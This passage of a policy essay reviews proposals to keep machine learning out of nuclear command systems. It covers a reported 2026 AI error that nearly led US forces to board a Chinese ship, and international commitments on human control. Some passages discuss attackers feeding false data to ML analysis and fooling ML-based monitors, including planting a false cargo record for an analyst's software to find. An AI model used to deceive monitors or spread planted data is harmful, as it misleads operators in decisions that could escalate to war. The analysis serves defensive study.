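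Schneider's scheme improves on the simple warning about entanglement. Losing one of many shared sensors should not frighten a state very much, but losing the centre that processes all their data might. Under this scheme, separating nuclear from conventional systems makes a misunderstanding less likely, but it also gives an attacker a clearer target if the nuclear network still has only a few hubs.

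Modern reconnaissance networks have many sensors but send the data to a few large processing centres, which increasingly use machine learning to analyse it. The software can help maintain a usable picture when some sensors fail, a benefit that Avin and Amadae largely leave out. The software also gives attackers a reason to corrupt the data instead of destroying equipment.

Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous kind. Attackers would find it extremely hard to disable a central command post, and disabling a single sensor would achieve little. Inserting false data may be more feasible. Operators who do not understand how an algorithm reached its result may struggle to judge which data are still sound, so a small manipulation could lead them to distrust the whole system. If their forces are already on alert and lower commanders have authority to launch, this confusion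 could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons.

She bases her ranking on reasoning about networks, not on a measured rate of such attacks. She acknowledges, however, that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber cause. An operator who distrusts the data may well decide to wait. That caution helps only while a person still makes the decision, so the wargame teams' interest in automation is worrying.

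### The false report about a Chinese ship

In 2026, bad data from a peripheral system brought two nuclear powers close to a clash. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

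Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the mistake look like ordinary, reliable work. The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

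The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. According to Schuler, the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond. Schuler and The Straits Times credit officials with catching the mistake, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst.

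If the account is right, it supports Avin and Amadae's concern about systems far from nuclear command. A chatbot on an analyst's desk would not normally count as part of a nuclear weapons system, but its mistake nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship by force. Schneider worries that people will lose trust in their data, whereas the problem here was too much trust. According to Schuler, CNN also found no single standard across the US military and intelligence agencies for checking information produced by AI.

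The case is weaker evidence about nuclear war. Nobody reported any role for nuclear forces, and boarding the ship could have led to their use only if China had responded with force and the fighting had then escalated. The source who spoke of a war was giving an opinion about what might have happened next.

It was also an error, not an attack. An adversary might still learn from it, because outsiders can influence the conclusions of a system that draws on public information. Without breaking into any military computer, someone who wanted a clash between China and the United States could plant a false cargo record and hope that an analyst's software would find it.

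## What the authors propose and what states have done

### Nuclear threats against hackers

A state that fears attacks on its nuclear systems could threaten to answer them with nuclear weapons. Avin and Amadae read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the government's public statement of its nuclear policy, as using the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter cyberattack. The review reserved the option of a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. The next administration's review, in 2022, still gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks.

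Avin and Amadae reject this approach. They write that deterrence has not worked well against spying, special operations and other covert actions, which cyber operations resemble. The victim may also fail to notice an intrusion, fail to recognise it as an attack, or blame the wrong country. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of avoiding each error, it would avoid all three only about half of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A new reason to launch nuclear weapons also creates one more way for a miscalculation or a false alarm to end in nuclear war.

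The point about false alarms is the most persuasive, because it holds even if the threat discourages most attackers. A software fault in a warning network would be more dangerous if official policy treated an attack on that network as grounds for a nuclear response. The historical point is weaker, because nobody expects a nuclear response to stolen documents. The failure to deter spying is therefore poor evidence about whether a state would dare to disable another's launch system. Lindsay expects few such attacks, partly because the attacker would fear retaliation. But that fear exists without a declared policy, which is a reason to doubt a declaration would add much.

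### What a state can do alone

Avin and Amadae first propose measures that a nuclear-armed state can take on its own. They say it should restrict digital technology in its NC4ISR systems, avoid putting autonomy and machine learning (ML) into them, and write these limits into its procurement rules. It should also rehearse attacks, get better at identifying attackers, adopt procedures that give leaders more time, and plan for quick recovery.

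A table in the chapter lists, for each target, ways to protect the system in peacetime, detect an opponent's probing and respond to an attack. The rows below are abridged, and the supply-chain row comes from the archived manuscript.

| Target | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC3 | Isolation, backups, formally verified software, no autonomy, no ML | Monitoring, testing, ability to attribute attacks | Quarantine, use backup, buy time, attribute |
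| Conventional ISR | Cost–benefit analysis, risk assessment, treat as nuclear if entangled | Monitoring (can use ML), long-term testing, ability to attribute attacks | Quarantine, decouple, use backup, counter |
| Supply chain | Trusted sources, security requirements, custom-built systems for NC3 | Monitoring (can use ML), testing, ability to attribute attacks | Assess, report, recall, upgrade |

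Suppose country B is replacing the computers in a missile command post. Under the NC3 row, it would choose software that the developers had proved free of certain kinds of flaw, keep the computers off outside networks, and refuse any component that used machine learning. If the staff noticed something odd, they would isolate the affected computer, switch to a backup and try to gain time before anyone made an irreversible decision.

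A satellite that photographs enemy tanks belongs to conventional ISR. B could use machine learning to analyse its pictures if an assessment found that the benefits outweighed the risks. But if the satellite also watches for missile launches, it is entangled, and B should treat it as nuclear. The row for nuclear ISR excludes both autonomy and machine learning.

In the supply chain, B might use machine learning to search purchase records for warning signs, such as a supplier that changed owners shortly before winning a contract.

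### Machine learning as a guard

Avin and Amadae allow ML-based monitoring for five of their nine targets: conventional ISR, personnel, public opinion, infrastructure and supply chains. They do not mention it for NC3, nuclear ISR or the procedures for making nuclear decisions.

An attacker can prepare inputs that fool a monitor of this kind, which is the weakness the ban is meant to keep out. In Avin and Amadae's own hacking scenario, country A disguises its traffic to get past defences that look for statistical anomalies. If the monitor only reads copies of the traffic and reports to a person, fooling it leaves country B no worse off than having no monitor, provided B has not cut back its other checks.

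A monitor that can act is more dangerous. If it can disconnect machines it classifies as compromised, an attacker could make a healthy relay look infected and trick B into cutting its own communications. Such a monitor could block a legitimate launch order, so by Avin and Amadae's test it would be part of the trusted computing base. They do not distinguish monitors that report from monitors that act, but doing so would make the exception much more consistent with the ban. The distinction would not remove the problem entirely, because an operator who trusted a monitor that only reports too much might still disconnect the healthy relay by hand.

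### How far the ban reaches

Avin and Amadae conclude that states should avoid integrating autonomy and machine learning into NC3 and NC4ISR systems. Read literally, this covers planning simulators, logistics software and most military image analysis. Elsewhere in the paper they are more flexible. They emphasize components close to critical decisions the most, and they expect militaries to try to use machine learning in conventional ISR, where they would accept a cost–benefit analysis and a full risk assessment as the minimum.

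This amounts to a sliding scale, which is more realistic than a ban. But the rule about entangled systems works against it, because the more satellites and intelligence systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, the more of the periphery falls back under the strict rule for nuclear systems.

A rule about equipment also does not control the information people bring to it. The false report about the Chinese ship began with an analyst's chatbot, which a purchasing rule for nuclear systems would probably not have covered. A government could instead list the warnings and assessments that would reach its leader in a nuclear crisis, and require staff to be able to confirm each one from a source that does not depend on machine learning. Avin and Amadae come close to this when they recommend redundant sensors and "diverse phenomena" for nuclear ISR, which could mean checking an infrared warning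 of a launch against radar.

### The case for some automation

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argue that avoiding automation altogether would mean giving up its benefits. Automation might make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce the risk of accidents and give leaders more time to decide. For example, if missiles will land in 25 minutes and passing on a launch order takes 10, a leader has 15 minutes. If automation cut the 10 minutes to 2, the leader would have 23.

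Avin and Amadae also suggest that uncrewed aircraft could relay messages if an enemy disabled the satellites, that networks could repair themselves after an attack, and that automation could help defend command systems against hackers. They acknowledge that many of these ideas are speculative and warn that a faster launch process may have fewer safeguards.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Horowitz and colleagues mostly mean software that follows hand-written rules, which nuclear forces have used for decades. They consider machine learning too immature to use in nuclear operations without human control. They add that nobody has data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack, so a learning system could at best report that something looked unusual.

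Some of Avin and Amadae's historical cases support their argument. During the cold war, the KGB developed a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and determine when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. VRYAN did not launch any weapons, but it may have made Soviet leaders more afraid, which is the kind of indirect effect that worries Avin and Amadae. The case involved no attacker and apparently no machine learning.

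Avin and Amadae also describe a failure that human control did not prevent. In 2003, US soldiers operating Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The operators made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems.

Scharre returned to the subject with Michael Depp in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026). They write that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. But work on nuclear uses of AI has not stopped, and Scharre and Depp cite its use in NC3 cybersecurity.

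Avin and Amadae could reply that they also want leaders to have more time, and that their table recommends it. They would seek it through procedures and doctrine rather than autonomous software that is harder to secure. They also write that autonomy and machine learning "currently" cannot be introduced without new vulnerabilities, so better evidence of security could change their conclusion.

That reply is strong where machine learning would interpret warnings, but much weaker for a simple program that reroutes a message when a relay fails, because developers can check the program's rules. The chapter's case against "autonomy" in NC3 does not distinguish between the two. Using AI to defend NC3 is the hardest case, because the table has no machine learning in that row, even for monitoring. An exception seems reasonable for a tool that flags suspicious traffic for a human analyst, but not for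 one that can shut down parts of the network.

### Norms between states

Because no state can control alone what its rivals do with machine learning, Avin and Amadae also propose three international measures:

- a norm against targeting NC4ISR systems and the people who work with nuclear weapons
- a norm against weaponising autonomy and machine learning, especially for cyberattacks and influence campaigns
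- sharing of good security practice and defences among nuclear-armed states, including the practice of keeping machine learning out of NC4ISR

Avin and Amadae argue that the United States could lose the most if a bug or an attack made part of Russia's nuclear command system malfunction, and that it therefore benefits if Russia's systems meet the best international standards.

This is convincing for unauthorised launches, since an American city is safer if nobody can steal control of a Russian missile. It is less obvious that US planners want Russia's missiles to work every time Russia's leaders order a launch. Avin and Amadae would answer that a Russia confident in its deterrent has less reason to launch early. A planner who hopes to limit damage in a war by disabling Russian missiles would disagree, and would be reluctant to share anything that made them harder to disable.

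The same disagreement affects the proposed norm against targeting command systems. Avin and Amadae assume that nuclear-armed states mainly want stability, in which case disrupting a rival's command system endangers everyone, including the attacker. But if Acton is right about dual-use systems, both sides in a conventional war have a strong reason to attack them. Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, who wrote the next chapter of Boulanin's volume, expect each side in a future war between advanced militaries to try to disrupt the other's sensors, communications and decision-making. They also worry about "left-of-launch" missile defence. Governments that invest in it are preparing to stop missiles before they take off, possibly by cyberattack, which the norm would forbid.

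Other countries would also struggle to verify that a state was keeping its promise, because they cannot count undiscovered intrusions the way they count missile silos from space. A state that asked inspectors to look for intruders in its command network would have to show them the network. The access that lets a state spy on a rival's forces may also let it sabotage them, and states are unlikely to give up intelligence that might warn them of an attack.

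A narrower agreement, in which states promise only not to disrupt systems whose main purpose is nuclear command, might have a better chance. It would not cover spying or most dual-use systems, so much of the danger from entanglement would remain. But a commander who refused to attack a protected system could point to a clear rule. The agreement would also give states some reason to separate nuclear from conventional systems, since only separate nuclear systems would be clearly protected.

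The norm against weaponising machine learning is even harder to define. Avin and Amadae want it to extend beyond the military, because techniques move easily from one field to another. For the same reason, a ban on the techniques would also restrict defenders, who use AI to find flaws in their own software. States could more plausibly limit what they do with these tools, but that would again require rules about targets.

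### What states have promised

So far, states have mostly promised human control over nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step and describe the overall progress as modest.

A promise to keep humans in control of launch does not rule out machine learning in supporting systems. A president who believes a threat assessment written by AI and orders an attack would not break that promise. Avin and Amadae are mainly concerned with how software shapes the president's view of the situation before the order.

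France and the United Kingdom have used broader language, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the systems that supply warnings and intelligence. The promise still requires only that people be involved, so an analyst could use machine learning throughout.

In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly thus accepts that AI may be part of NC3, which Avin and Amadae want to prevent,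 but it shares several of their concerns, including intrusion, malfunction and misleading outputs.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), all the nuclear weapon states opposed it or abstained. The United States voted against the resolution even though it quotes the 2024 US commitment. The vote does not mean the United States has abandoned human control over launch, because the resolution covers all of NC3 and also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use.

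In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects the vote to a wider change in US policy. The United States supported a more general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying that it risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over the technology. If that remains the US position, formal international rules of the kind Avin and Amadae propose will be difficult to negotiate.

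Neither the countries' promises nor the resolution on nuclear command restricts cyber operations against nuclear systems or keeps machine learning out of the periphery.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear operations. This sounds inconsistent with Scharre and Depp's "back seat", but the difference may come partly from what each source counts as a nuclear system. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Those are close to the areas where Scharre and Depp report the most activity. If so, AI is spreading fastest in the systems surrounding the core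 of nuclear command, as Avin and Amadae predicted.

Williams argues that a human in the loop is "not sufficient" when leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on AI. She wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These reviews are regular, independent examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to reduce the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network (2026) published a joint statement urging nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. The statement mentioned both AI in warning systems and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

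Reviews are more practical than new norms because each state can conduct its own without negotiating. The United States finished one in 2024 and briefed Congress on it. NTI has since held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan.

Williams's proposal resembles Avin and Amadae's unilateral measures, but they endorsed a 2018 NTI recommendation against integrating such technology into the systems that run nuclear forces. Because AI is already arriving, Williams asks governments to find out where it is and what could go wrong. A review could still lead to a ban on machine learning in a particular system, and it would give officials better grounds for deciding how far the ban should extend. But a state would probably keep the most useful findings secret because they would reveal its weaknesses, so its rivals would have little more reason to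 trust its systems.
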